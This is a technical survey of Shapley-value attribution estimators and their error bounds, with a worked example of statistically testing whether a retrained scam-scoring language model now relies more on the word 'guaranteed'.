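*Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to detect changes in attributions without computing them, which avoids the explainer's error and the need to sample coalitions. The method is for models that keep learning after deployment, where old explanations can become outdated. Attributions add up to the output minus a baseline value, so if that difference changes for the same input, at least one attribution has changed. Comparing single moments could still pick up noise, so the method looks for changes across groups of similar recent inputs. It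 can miss changes that cancel. For example, if an update moves 0.2 of the output from one phrase's attribution to another's, the total stays the same and the method detects no change.

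## Estimators with lower variance and proven error bounds

Extra sampling soon requires too much compute on long inputs, so researchers have looked for ways to make estimates more accurate with the same number of model calls.

### Paired sampling

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, which contains the players the coalition leaves out. In permutation sampling, this means running each order of arrival forwards and then backwards.

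Suppose a review contains "not", "good" and "slow", and "slow" lowers the score by 0.1 whatever else is present. One order and its reverse give these contributions:

| Order of arrival | "good" | "not" | "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good", "not", "slow" | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| "slow", "not", "good" | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.1 |

The averages are the exact Shapley values. In any order, whichever of "not" and "good" comes later receives the whole interaction of −0.7. Reversing the order gives the interaction to the other word, so each receives half on average, as the Shapley value requires.

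The same cancellation happens for every pair of players at once. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that one order and its reverse give exact shares whenever no interaction involves more than two players. The SHAP library's documentation had stated this property without a published proof. Evaluating both orders takes $2L$ model calls, or 1,000 for a text of 500 tokens. Paired KernelSHAP is also exact in this case, once it has enough different coalitions to determine the shares.

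Averaging over one order and its reverse does not cancel the sampling error from interactions among three or more events. For example, if a model raises a flag only when three events are all present, the last event added in each order gets all the credit. The average then gives the events shares of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, while the exact shares are 1/3 each.

A rearrangement of the Shapley formula shows what pairing removes. Each coalition containing player $i$ has the same weight as its complement, but with the opposite sign, so

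$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(L-|S|)!}{L!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)\bigr].$$

The shares depend only on the differences between the scores of complementary coalitions. Adding 0.1 to the scores of both one-word reviews, "good" and "not", would leave the shares in "not good" at 0.05 and −0.45, but it would raise the standard deviation of a single marginal contribution from 0.35 to 0.45, making ordinary sampling noisier. Paired sampling avoids this added noise. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved the general result for regression in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. They split the value function into an odd part, which changes sign between a coalition and its complement, and an even part, which does not. Pairing makes the regression fit the two parts separately, and only the odd part affects the shares.

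Pairing is not guaranteed to help when the number of calls is fixed. Mayer and Wüthrich's proof that it lowers KernelSHAP's variance compares $n$ pairs with $n$ single coalitions, which take half as many calls. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that pairing halves the number of independent observations, but in their tests with 10,000 calls it reduced the error on every dataset. On the 500-token filter, where any one token is enough to raise the output to 1, pairing would barely help, because an order and its reverse credit two different tokens, much as two independent orders would.

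Permutation sampling has another advantage for long texts. If the paragraphs of a letter do not interact with each other, every order gives each paragraph its exact total, and only the split within each paragraph is uncertain. KernelSHAP lacks this property. In a five-player example by Mayer and Wüthrich, two players interacted only with each other and the other three had more complex interactions. One order and its reverse gave exact shares for the first two, while the largest error among the other three was 0.88.

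### Control variates

A control variate is a second quantity, estimated from the same random sample, whose exact value is known. Its error indicates how far the sample has pushed the main estimate off. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, apply this idea in a method called ControlSHAP. They approximate the model near the input by a simple function $g$, whose exact Shapley values $\phi_i(g)$ they can compute, and estimate the shares of both functions from the same coalitions. The corrected share is

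$$\hat\phi_i^{\,\text{CV}}=\hat\phi_i-\alpha\bigl(\hat\phi_i(g)-\phi_i(g)\bigr).$$

For example, if the sampled estimate of a token's share in the approximation is 0.12 and the exact value is 0.10, the same sample probably overstates that token's share in the model too. With $\alpha=1$, the method subtracts 0.02 from the model's estimate. If the two estimates have correlation $\rho$, the best $\alpha$ leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance. With a correlation of 0.95, this removes about 90% of the variance and cuts the standard error to about a third.

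The approximation comes from the model's derivatives. With independent filling, it includes second derivatives, which capture interactions between pairs of features. With conditional filling, it is linear, and the method treats the features as normally distributed.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested five tabular datasets. The four real ones have about 20 features on average. They explained 40 inputs 50 times each, using 1,000 coalitions per run. The table gives the reduction in KernelSHAP's variance on neural networks for the five features with the largest shares.

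| Filling | Simulated data | Bank marketing | Breast cancer | Census income | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 22% | 25% | 86% | −1% | 80% |
| Conditional | 51% | 40% | 92% | 51% | 87% |

The often-quoted 90% reduction is thus the best case, and the correction achieved no reduction on the census data with independent filling. For random forests, whose output changes in steps, the reductions on real data ranged from 1% to 24%.

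Goldwasser and Hooker say that their correction can be combined with other ways of reducing variance, including paired sampling. With independent filling, adding it to paired sampling should help little. The approximation contains no interactions among more than two features, so paired sampling already estimates its shares without coalition-sampling error, and the correction is zero except for noise from the background rows.

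There are no results for text. The normal distribution used for conditional filling has no natural counterpart for words, and an approximation around the full input may predict the output poorly when half the tokens are missing. In the 500-token filter, removing one or two tokens leaves the output at 1, so a local approximation would be flat and could not correct anything.

### Drawing coalitions of every size

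LeverageSHAP (Musco and Witter, 2025) keeps KernelSHAP's regression but samples coalitions by their leverage scores, which measure how strongly each observation can influence the regression's solution. For the Shapley regression, this means drawing every coalition size equally often and adjusting the weights to compensate. With 100 tokens, about 52% of LeverageSHAP's coalitions contain between 25 and 75 tokens, compared with 22% of KernelSHAP's.

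Liu and colleagues calculated how many samples are enough to make their formula for the leading error reliable. For $L$ players, the number grows as $L\log^4 L$ for KernelSHAP and $L\log^2 L$ for LeverageSHAP. These results leave constants unspecified, so we can't tell from them whether 5,000 calls are enough for 500 tokens. Boetius and colleagues found that LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP on small neural networks for tabular data, where they could compute exact shares.

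Liu and colleagues choose the sampling rule separately for each prediction. Their method, EASE, first runs the model on a pilot sample of coalitions to find which coalition sizes are most informative and to fit an approximation of the model. It then uses the remaining model calls to estimate what the approximation misses. They report lower errors than existing methods for the same number of calls.

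### OddSHAP

LeverageSHAP's remaining error comes from interactions that an additive fit misses. Fumagalli and colleagues' method, OddSHAP, adds the most important of these to the regression:

1. Sample coalitions in complementary pairs and run the model on them.
2. Fit boosted decision trees that predict the output from which players are present.
3. Use the trees to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of players.
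4. Repeat the regression with those interactions included, and compute the exact Shapley values of the fitted function.

The restriction to odd numbers depends on how the method represents interactions. Its term for a set of players is +1 if a coalition contains an even number of them and −1 otherwise. When the set has an even number of members, the term has the same value for a coalition and its complement, so it cannot affect any player's share.

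Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on 30 predictions per dataset, with about 100 model calls per player. The table gives mean squared errors in units of $10^{-5}$. RegressionMSR also fits decision trees, then corrects their error by sampling.

| Data | Players | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (DistilBERT) | 14 tokens | 62 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
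| Photographs (vision transformer) | 16 patches | 12 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Breast cancer (tabular) | 30 features | 11 | 3.2 | 30 | 0.42 |
| Synthetic table | 60 features | 13 | 2.6 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Health survey (tabular) | 79 features | 350 | 62 | 24 | 5.8 |

On the three tabular datasets, OddSHAP's error was 8 to 16 times smaller than LeverageSHAP's. On text and images it was only two to three times smaller, and RegressionMSR did slightly better than OddSHAP. The models for the tabular data were boosted decision trees, which probably made their interactions easier for OddSHAP to find with its own trees.

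Deep networks may also have more complicated interactions. A competing method that assumes no interactions among five or more players worked well on most of the tree models, but its errors on the text and image networks were 35 to 40 times as large as OddSHAP's. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that a few small interactions approximate a language model well, because an approximation can be good overall and still have errors large enough to matter at this level of accuracy.

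The text result is weak evidence about long documents. Fourteen tokens form 16,384 coalitions, and the test evaluated 1,440 of them, almost 9%. No feasible number of model calls would cover a noticeable fraction of the coalitions of 500 tokens. OddSHAP also requires ten calls for each term in its regression. With 500 tokens, the first 5,000 calls are enough only for the tokens' own terms, and another 1,000 calls add 100 interactions, although there are about 20.7 million possible three-token interactions. With fewer than 5,000 calls, the method returns the Shapley values of the decision trees, which may differ systematically from the model's.

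### Repeatable answers with a hidden bias

KernelSHAP gives the same answer every time if the software always uses the same coalitions. One simple choice is to use all the coalitions that contain exactly one player and all those that leave out exactly one. The regression then gives each player the average of its contribution when it joins first and its contribution when it joins last, plus a correction, equal for all players, that makes the shares add up to the total.

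Suppose a history has 100 events, and the output is 1 if three particular events are all present and 0 otherwise. Each of the three contributes 0 when it arrives first and 1 when it arrives last, so its average is 0.5. The correction then subtracts 0.005 from every event's value. Every run therefore gives 0.495 to each of the three events and −0.005 to each of the other 97, although the exact shares are 1/3 and 0.

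Amortised estimation removes run-to-run variation by training a second network to predict attributions directly. Most of the computation happens once, during training. Yang and colleagues trained a BERT-based network on shares estimated with 25 orderings, using up to 25,000 Yelp reviews and almost 10,000 MNLI examples. The network explained a new text in less than 50 milliseconds, up to 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples.

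Accuracy here is the correlation between each method's token rankings and those from 25 orderings. The reference rankings are noisy, so even the exact shares would not reach a correlation of 1.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Amortised network | 0.61 | 0.42 |

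Compared with KernelSHAP using 2,000 samples, the network did better on Yelp and much worse on MNLI. In a second test, which masked the highest-ranked tokens and measured the fall in accuracy, the network was less faithful than this baseline on both datasets.

The trained network does not query the classifier when it explains a text, so its errors come from what it failed to learn. It may give a rare word the share that similar words had in training, even if the classifier treats that word differently. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried adding a few fresh orderings to the prediction. On Yelp, this raised the correlation to 0.64 with two orderings and 0.71 with five, compared with 0.52 and 0.69 for the same orderings alone, so the network's benefit had almost disappeared by five orderings.

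This speed causes a problem when comparing two versions of a model. If the classifier changes but the explanation network does not, the attributions for a given text and label stay the same. Retraining the explanation network introduces another kind of noise. Copies trained on the same data with different seeds had a rank correlation of 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. Retraining is also slow. Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 Yelp examples gave good results, but at 184 seconds each, computing new training attributions would take over 250 hours on one GPU.

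### Verified SHAP

Verified SHAP returns an interval that is guaranteed to contain the exact share. It bounds the network's output for whole blocks of coalitions. In each block, some players are present, some are absent and the rest are undecided. To get these bounds, it passes the possible range of inputs through the network layer by layer. It combines the bounds using the blocks' Shapley weights, then splits the blocks that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty.

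The unit $\max(0,\ 2a+b-1)$ is a small example of the process. While $b$ is undecided, the output is between 1 and 2 with $a$ present and 0 with $a$ absent, so the share of $a$ must be between 1 and 2. Splitting on $b$ gives a contribution of 1 when $b$ is absent and 2 when it is present. Each case has weight 1/2, so the share of $a$ is 1.5, whereas DeepLIFT gives 1.33.

Boetius and colleagues needed a median of 316 seconds to compute exact shares for 25 tabular features. For up to 30 features, they could usually bound every share to within 1% of the output in about five minutes. With 60 features, they got bounds within 10% of the output in 13 seconds. An interval of ±10% often won't show whether a share is positive or negative, because the average share among 60 features is under 2% of the output.

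Running time depends less on the size of the network than on how complicated its output is. On one dataset, it grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, for networks with a single hidden layer of up to 32,768 units. Most of the tabular networks were much smaller, with one to three hidden layers of at most 64 units. The image networks were convolutional, and the largest had about 18 million parameters, judging by its layer sizes. Boetius and colleagues allowed two hours for each explanation of the larger image networks.

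None of the networks tested was a transformer. Llama-3.1-8B has over 400 times as many parameters as the largest of them, and a text may have hundreds of tokens that cannot be merged into blocks with constant output. In the worst case, the number of blocks still doubles with every added player. For now, the method is most useful for checking faster estimators on small networks. The width of its first, loose bounds closely predicted how many blocks it would need, so those bounds can also be used to identify hard cases early.

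### What 5,000 calls buy for 500 tokens

No published test compares these methods on a text with several hundred players, so the expected accuracy has to come from calculation. For KernelSHAP and similar regressions, let $r$ be the typical gap between the model's outputs and the best additive fit. If the gap behaves like noise unrelated to which players are present, then for large $L$ the standard error of a share after $n$ coalitions is roughly

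$$r\sqrt{\frac{2H}{n}},\qquad H=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{L-1}.$$

With 500 tokens and 5,000 calls, this is about $0.05\,r$.

Suppose the full text scores 1, the reference input scores 0 and the typical gap is 0.1. The standard error is then about 0.005, more than twice the average share of 0.002. A token with a share of 0.05 would still stand out. Two tokens with shares of 0.020 and 0.015 would be ranked in the wrong order in about a quarter of runs, and the order of the hundreds of tokens with smaller shares would be mostly noise.

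| Method | What can be expected at this budget |
|---|---|
| Paired permutation sampling | Exact shares if interactions involve at most two tokens; otherwise only five orders and their reverses |
| LeverageSHAP | A standard error of roughly 5% of the typical gap, and less if very small and very large coalitions fit well |
| ControlSHAP | A smaller error if a local approximation predicts the model well, which nobody has tested on text |
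| OddSHAP | The same as LeverageSHAP, because the budget leaves no room for interactions |
| Amortised network | An immediate answer with an unknown bias that extra calls to the explanation network cannot reduce |
| Verified SHAP | No demonstrated bounds for transformers |

The sampling methods are too imprecise when redundancy is heavy. For the 500-token filter, 5,000 calls are enough for about ten orders and give a standard error of 0.014. Paired KernelSHAP would do no better, at about 0.02. Both errors are far larger than the exact share of 0.002.

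The closest measurements, from Yang and colleagues' repeated KernelSHAP runs on Yelp, are consistent with this. With 2,000 to 8,000 samples, two runs agreed on only half to three quarters of their top five tokens. Pairing or a better choice of coalitions would probably increase that agreement, but no one has measured by how much on long texts. Grouping the 500 tokens into 50 passages would raise the number of model calls per player from 10 to 100, the level at which Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP. The explanation would then identify only which passages mattered, not which tokens.

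## Testing whether an apparent anomaly is real

Suppose a bank uses a language model to score customers' messages for scam risk. After retraining the model, an engineer explains a 500-token message again and finds that the share of one token, "guaranteed", has risen from 0.02 to 0.09. Each explanation averages 25 random orderings, and the token's share has a standard error of 0.03 in each. To find out whether the model now relies more on the word, the engineer can run these checks in order.

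| Check | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun both explanations with new seeds, or compute confidence intervals | Sampling error, if the difference is much larger than the noise | Bias, which repeats in every run |
| Use the same reference input and players for both models | A changed reference or grouping | A difference that exists only for that reference |
| Correct for the number of tokens compared | One chance movement among hundreds | A real change too small to pass the stricter test |
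| Repeat the comparison on fresh coalitions | A lucky first draw | Bias |
| Edit real messages and compare the models' outputs | A difference confined to masked inputs | Reliance on the word that other words in the message hide |

An engineer who only wants to know whether customers now get different scores can start with the last check.

### Measuring the noise

The engineer first explains the message several more times with the old model, which hasn't changed. Each rerun has to redraw everything that was random the first time, including any sampled background rows and stored model outputs. The new model needs its own reruns, because stronger interactions would make its shares noisier. The standard error is itself uncertain by about 35% with five runs and about 16% with twenty.

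With permutation sampling, one run is enough to estimate the standard error of a token's SHAP value, because each ordering gives a separate marginal contribution for the token. If the contributions from 25 orderings have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.15/√25 = 0.03.

KernelSHAP's regression returns only one set of shares, so estimating its error takes more work. Covert and Lee run extra regressions on small batches of $m$ coalitions, measure how much the results vary, and multiply that variance by $m/n$ to estimate the variance for all $n$ coalitions. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved that KernelSHAP's estimates are approximately normal in large samples, which justifies the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. Their variance formula matched the observed spread with as few as 256 samples, but this was in a four-player game with only 14 coalitions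 to draw, so each was drawn about 18 times on average.

Small batches are risky on long texts. When Goldwasser and Hooker tested ControlSHAP, the batch method occasionally produced badly wrong variances, and they warn that each batch must be large enough to determine the shares. With 500 tokens, that means at least 499 coalitions per batch, and a regression on barely that many can be far noisier than the $m/n$ rule assumes. Goldwasser and Hooker got more reliable results from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the coalitions already evaluated, with replacement, and refits the regression, so it needs no further model calls.

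Covert and Lee also propose a rule for when to stop sampling. If $\hat s_i$ is the estimated standard error of player $i$'s share, the run has converged when

$$\max_i \hat s_i < t\,\bigl(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\bigr),$$

with $t=0.01$, for example. Because variance falls as $1/n$, the same quantities forecast how many samples the run will need:

$$\hat N=n\left(\frac{\max_i \hat s_i}{t\,(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i)}\right)^2.$$

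Suppose the shares in the scam message range from −0.10 to 0.20 and the largest standard error is 0.03. The rule requires a standard error of 0.003, so the engineer would need 100 times as many orderings, or about 1.25 million model calls per explanation. Even then, the standard error could exceed the average share, which is at most 0.002 if the score is a probability. On a long text, passing this test means the largest shares have settled, but the order of the small ones can still be mostly noise.

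*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesSHAP, a Bayesian method that runs KernelSHAP's regression but treats whatever the additive fit misses as normally distributed noise. It gives each SHAP value a credible interval, which is a range of plausible values. In tests on two tabular datasets and on images, the 95% intervals from 100 perturbed inputs contained the reference values between 87.9% and 98.4% of the time.

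The reference values came from the same method with 10,000 perturbed inputs, so the test covers sampling error but not bias. Slack and colleagues also use a pilot run to predict how many more samples an explanation needs. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the predictions ranged from 200 to 20,000, so a sample size that is ample for one input can be far too small for another.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) tested such intervals on short texts, using models that choose among options supplied by the user. Each text was divided into at most eight units (words or spans), few enough to compute the exact shares. Covert and Lee's 90% intervals contained the exact value 90.8% of the time with five units and 89.6% with eight. When Brom and Weigang rounded the model's probabilities to two decimals, as one commercial API does, coverage fell to 59.2% on Portuguese texts and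 63.2% on English ones. BayesSHAP's 90% intervals contained the exact value only about a third of the time.

This test divided the log-odds of the model's choice into shares. A probability displayed as 1.00 can be anything from 0.995 upwards, so its log-odds could be 5.3 or far higher. More sampling cannot recover the precision lost to rounding, and the intervals don't account for that loss. An engineer who explains a model through an API should therefore find out how the API rounds probabilities before trusting an interval.

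### Holding the reference and the players fixed

Both explanations of the scam message need the same reference input, the same background rows if there are any, and the same players. If the retrained model has a new tokeniser that splits "guaranteed" in two, the engineer can use whole words as players for both models.

Once the comparison is fair, it is worth varying these choices. The engineer might replace absent words with padding, then a mask token, then plausible text, making the same change for both models each time. If the share of "guaranteed" rises by about 0.07 in all three cases, the result doesn't depend on one artificial filler. If it rises only with padding, the models may differ mainly in how they respond to padding.

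If the background rows are sampled, the engineer should also draw several new sets and use each set for both models. A difference between the models that changes sign from one set to another depends on which rows were sampled.

Changing the grouping can remove sampling error. The engineer can cut the message into eight passages, one of them the sentence with "guaranteed", and calculate exact passage shares by evaluating every coalition. This takes 256 calls per model, whereas 25 orderings of the tokens take 12,525. In Brom and Weigang's experiments, the exact calculation needed a median of 64 calls per text, compared with 514 for their KernelSHAP runs.

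If the sentence's exact share has also risen, the suspicion about the token becomes more plausible. If it has stayed the same, the model may have moved credit to "guaranteed" from a neighbouring word, such as "returns" in "guaranteed returns". The passage shares cannot show which word gained credit.

### Using the same coalitions for both models

If the engineer explains the two models with independent orderings, the ratio of the change to its standard error is

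$$\frac{0.09-0.02}{\sqrt{0.03^2+0.03^2}}=\frac{0.07}{0.042}=1.65.$$

Even if nothing had changed, about one token in ten, or about 50 of the 500, would move at least this far. The Bonferroni correction for 500 comparisons tests each token at a level of 0.05/500 = 0.0001, which requires a ratio of 3.89, and the observed ratio is far below that. Reaching 3.89 with independent runs would take about 140 orderings per model instead of 25, if the estimated change stayed at 0.07.

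There is a cheaper way to reach it. If the engineer explains both models with the same orderings and background rows, much of the sampling error is common to both runs and cancels in the difference. With standard error $s$ in each run and correlation $\rho$ between the two estimates,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_{\text{new}}-\hat\phi_{\text{old}})=2s^2(1-\rho).$$

The difference between two independent SHAP estimates, each with variance $s^2$, has variance $2s^2$. Using the same coalitions for both estimates multiplies this variance by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.042 to 0.013, and the ratio of the difference to its standard error rises to 5.2. The number of model calls stays the same.

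In an ordering where "guaranteed" comes after several phrases that already make the message look like a scam, it probably adds little to either model's score, but if it comes early, it may add a lot to both. Subtracting one model's marginal contribution from the other's within each ordering removes this shared variation.

The engineer can get the standard error directly from the 25 differences, one per ordering, without calculating the correlation. In this example their standard deviation is 0.067, so the standard error is 0.067/√25 = 0.013. Estimating the standard deviation from only 25 differences raises the required ratio from 3.89 to about 4.65, but the observed ratio of 5.2 still exceeds that. This assumes that the differences are roughly normal, which they aren't if a few rare orderings produce most of the change, as they would in the 500-token filter.

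Shared coalitions are most useful when an update leaves the model's outputs unchanged, because the attributions are then identical too and there are no false alarms. For the 500-token filter, this removes the 46 false flags that independent runs would produce on average. A language model that samples its answers still adds separate noise to each run, even with shared coalitions.

The benefit depends on how similarly the models respond to masked inputs. With a correlation of 0.5, the ratio would be only 2.3, and a ratio of 3.89 requires a correlation of at least 0.82. A thorough retraining could leave the correlation well below that. Using the same coalitions for both models also makes only the estimated difference more precise. The engineer could conclude that the share rose by roughly 0.07, but the estimates of 0.02 and 0.09 would each still have a standard error of 0.03.

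Saving the list of coalitions is safer than relying on a common seed. Some estimators select later coalitions based on the model's early outputs, so two models can receive different coalitions even with the same seed.

### Changes among the top tokens

An engineer may instead notice that a different token now ranks first. Testing every pair of 500 tokens involves 124,750 comparisons, for which the Bonferroni correction would require a ratio of about 5.1. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this stricter threshold by testing only whether the token observed to rank first has the largest true share, while accounting for its selection from the same data. This often reduces to an ordinary test between the top two tokens.

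For more than a quarter of the German Credit inputs tested, the samples were not sufficient to confirm the top-ranked feature at the 5% level. If the top-ranked feature is uncertain before an update, a different one afterwards is weak evidence of a change.

Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP@k*, guarantee a set of top features rather than their order. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every feature in the reported set has a share no more than $\epsilon$ below the true $k$-th largest. Their method gives each of the $d$ features a confidence interval with an error probability of $\delta/d$. It stops sampling when the highest upper bound outside the set is at most $\epsilon$ above the lowest lower bound inside it. Features that are clearly in or out can keep wide intervals, which saves samples.

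On four credit datasets with 11 to 61 features, this took 1.2 to 14.2 times fewer model calls than narrowing every interval to $\epsilon$. Finding the top four of 61 features with KernelSHAP still took about 27,600 calls at $\epsilon=0.005$.

Goldwasser and Hooker object that the guarantee allows wrong features into the set. This tolerance is often an advantage for detecting changes in a model, because a swap between two features within $\epsilon$ of each other rarely matters. However, two correct runs can report different sets. A more serious weakness is that the method rechecks its intervals after each batch of samples but divides $\delta$ only among the features, not among the checks.

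### Confirming on fresh coalitions

Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely in any of these tests, as when an engineer keeps adding orderings until the ratio passes 3.89 and then stops. Goldwasser and Hooker describe two remedies. One is a sequential test, which stays valid however often the engineer checks but requires stronger evidence. The other is to discard the old samples after an inconclusive test and draw new ones, using the discarded data only to decide how many to draw.

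Sampling new coalitions also corrects for the bias from choosing the token because its SHAP value changed. The largest of 500 estimated changes is likely to be an overestimate, since sampling error helped make it the largest. The errors in the new sample are independent of that choice.

The confirmation run can be small because the engineer now tests one token instead of 500, so a ratio of about 2 is enough. If the true change is 0.07 and the two models again share orderings, with a correlation of 0.9, about a dozen new orderings would confirm the change nine times out of ten. With independent orderings, each model would need nearly a hundred. Both numbers roughly quadruple if the true change is only half as large, so planning for a smaller change than the first run showed is wise. An engineer who carries three suspicious tokens forward should raise the required ratio to about 2.4.

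### Editing real messages

The engineer may now be confident that the exact share has changed, but the cause could still be inputs that no customer would write. Brom and Weigang compared two versions of a commercial model, which made the same decision on 98.6% of Portuguese texts and 99.1% of English ones. Yet for 13% of the Portuguese words or spans and 10% of the English ones, the effect of removing the unit differed between versions by more than rounding could explain. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation, because about 5% of the model's probabilities moved by more than 0.01 when Brom and Weigang repeated the same request.

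To test behaviour directly, the engineer can collect 400 recent messages that contain "guaranteed", copy each one with a natural replacement for the word, and score both versions with both models. For each message, the engineer calculates how much the replacement lowers each model's score, then subtracts the old model's fall from the new model's. If the average fall has grown from 0.01 to 0.05 and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.01, so the increase is four standard errors. The test takes 1,600 model calls, far fewer than one explanation with 25 orderings, and it covers 400 messages, whereas the attribution explained only one.

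Deleting the word is easier, but it reintroduces SHAP's masking problem. Removing "guaranteed" from "We offer guaranteed returns" leaves a grammatical sentence, but removing it from "your return is guaranteed" leaves "your return is". The two models may respond differently to that broken sentence, even when both receive the same edited text.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* measured the problem on short film reviews. It removed the tokens that KernelSHAP ranked highest, between 10% and 50% of the text, and counted how often the model assigned the altered review a lower likelihood than 99% of ordinary reviews. The table shows the results for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model.

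| How the test changed the tokens | General chat version | Version fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Deletion | 81.4% | 0.6% |
| Attention masking | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Replacement by another language model | 1.7–6.4% | 0.7–0.9% |

The fine-tuned version treated hardly any of the edits as unusual, perhaps because fine-tuning had made it less sensitive to how natural a text is. The choice of edit also affected which attribution methods looked best. For the chat version, the rankings agreed across the three language models that wrote the replacements, but not across the cruder edits.

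The same experiment can show that an explanation is uninformative. The goal was to reverse the model's prediction by replacing as few tokens as possible. With one of the editing models, using KernelSHAP's ranking on the fine-tuned version required changing 44.1% of the tokens on average, almost the same as picking tokens at random (44.6%). A simple gradient score required only 33.5%. A ranking that was mostly sampling error would produce a result like KernelSHAP's.

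Natural replacements have their own faults. An editing model can change more than the suspect word's meaning, or exploit a shortcut that the scoring model uses. A close synonym such as "assured" may have the same effect as "guaranteed" and hide the model's reliance on the idea. Using several replacements, some with a neutral meaning, makes the test less dependent on any one of them. The engineer can also insert the word into messages that lack it.

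A null result may only mean that the message contains other evidence. In an example from Brom and Weigang, the model classified a Portuguese request for notifications about calendar events with a probability of 0.9999, and removing any single word left the decision unchanged. In a question about the time difference between California and New York, one word accounted for almost all of the 0.997 probability. The model's confidence was high in both cases, so it did not show which decision depended on a single word.

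When a message is redundant, the engineer has to edit several words together. Brom and Weigang tested whether the pairwise Shapley interaction index can find such words. The index measures how far the joint effect of two words differs from the sum of their separate effects, averaged over coalitions. They planted two interchangeable invented words in a model's training data, and the index detected the redundancy with an F1 score of 0.90, even with rounded outputs.

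### Agreement between methods

A second explanation method adds evidence only if it would probably have given a different result had the first been wrong. Suppose two methods each flag five of the 500 tokens and their errors are unrelated. By chance, they would share a token only about 5% of the time, so if both flag "guaranteed", sampling error is an unlikely explanation. If both methods used the same coalitions, the same error could easily have affected both results.

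KernelSHAP and permutation sampling with separate random draws can be used to check each other's sampling error, but not the choice of reference input if both replace absent words with padding. BayesSHAP is an even weaker check on KernelSHAP. Slack and colleagues note that its central estimate equals KernelSHAP's when both use the same weights, so agreement on the same samples is guaranteed. They also acknowledge that BayesSHAP shares KernelSHAP's vulnerability to models designed to behave differently on masked inputs.

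Seemingly different methods can also share a bias, as DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP do for the unit $\max(0,\ 2a+b-1)$. Editing real messages is a better check on any of these methods than comparing it with another, because editing requires neither a reference input nor a sample of coalitions.

Disagreement between two methods needs the same care, since both can be correct if they measure different things. For example, if either of two phrases is enough to trigger an alert, removing only one of them changes nothing, while the Shapley value gives each phrase half the credit.

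### Stable but wrong

Reruns, confidence intervals and newly sampled coalitions all measure how much an estimate varies. An explainer that always gives the same answer passes these checks even when the answer is wrong. With a fixed background, for example, DeepSHAP has a measured standard error of zero, so any difference between two models, however small, appears statistically significant, even if it comes entirely from bias.

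Checking whether an explanation is correct requires a known answer, and training a model on a simple rule doesn't reliably supply one. Brom and Weigang planted a word that decided the label on its own. The model learned the rule almost perfectly, but the word's effects and interactions had the expected pattern in only 35% to 38% of test texts, because the model had implemented the rule in a different form.

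Exact shares are a better standard where they are feasible to compute. The engineer can run the explainer on the eight-passage version of the scam message and compare its output with the exact shares, which would reveal a bias at the passage level. An explainer that passes this test could still be wrong about the 500 tokens, because the eight-passage version never separates the words within a passage.
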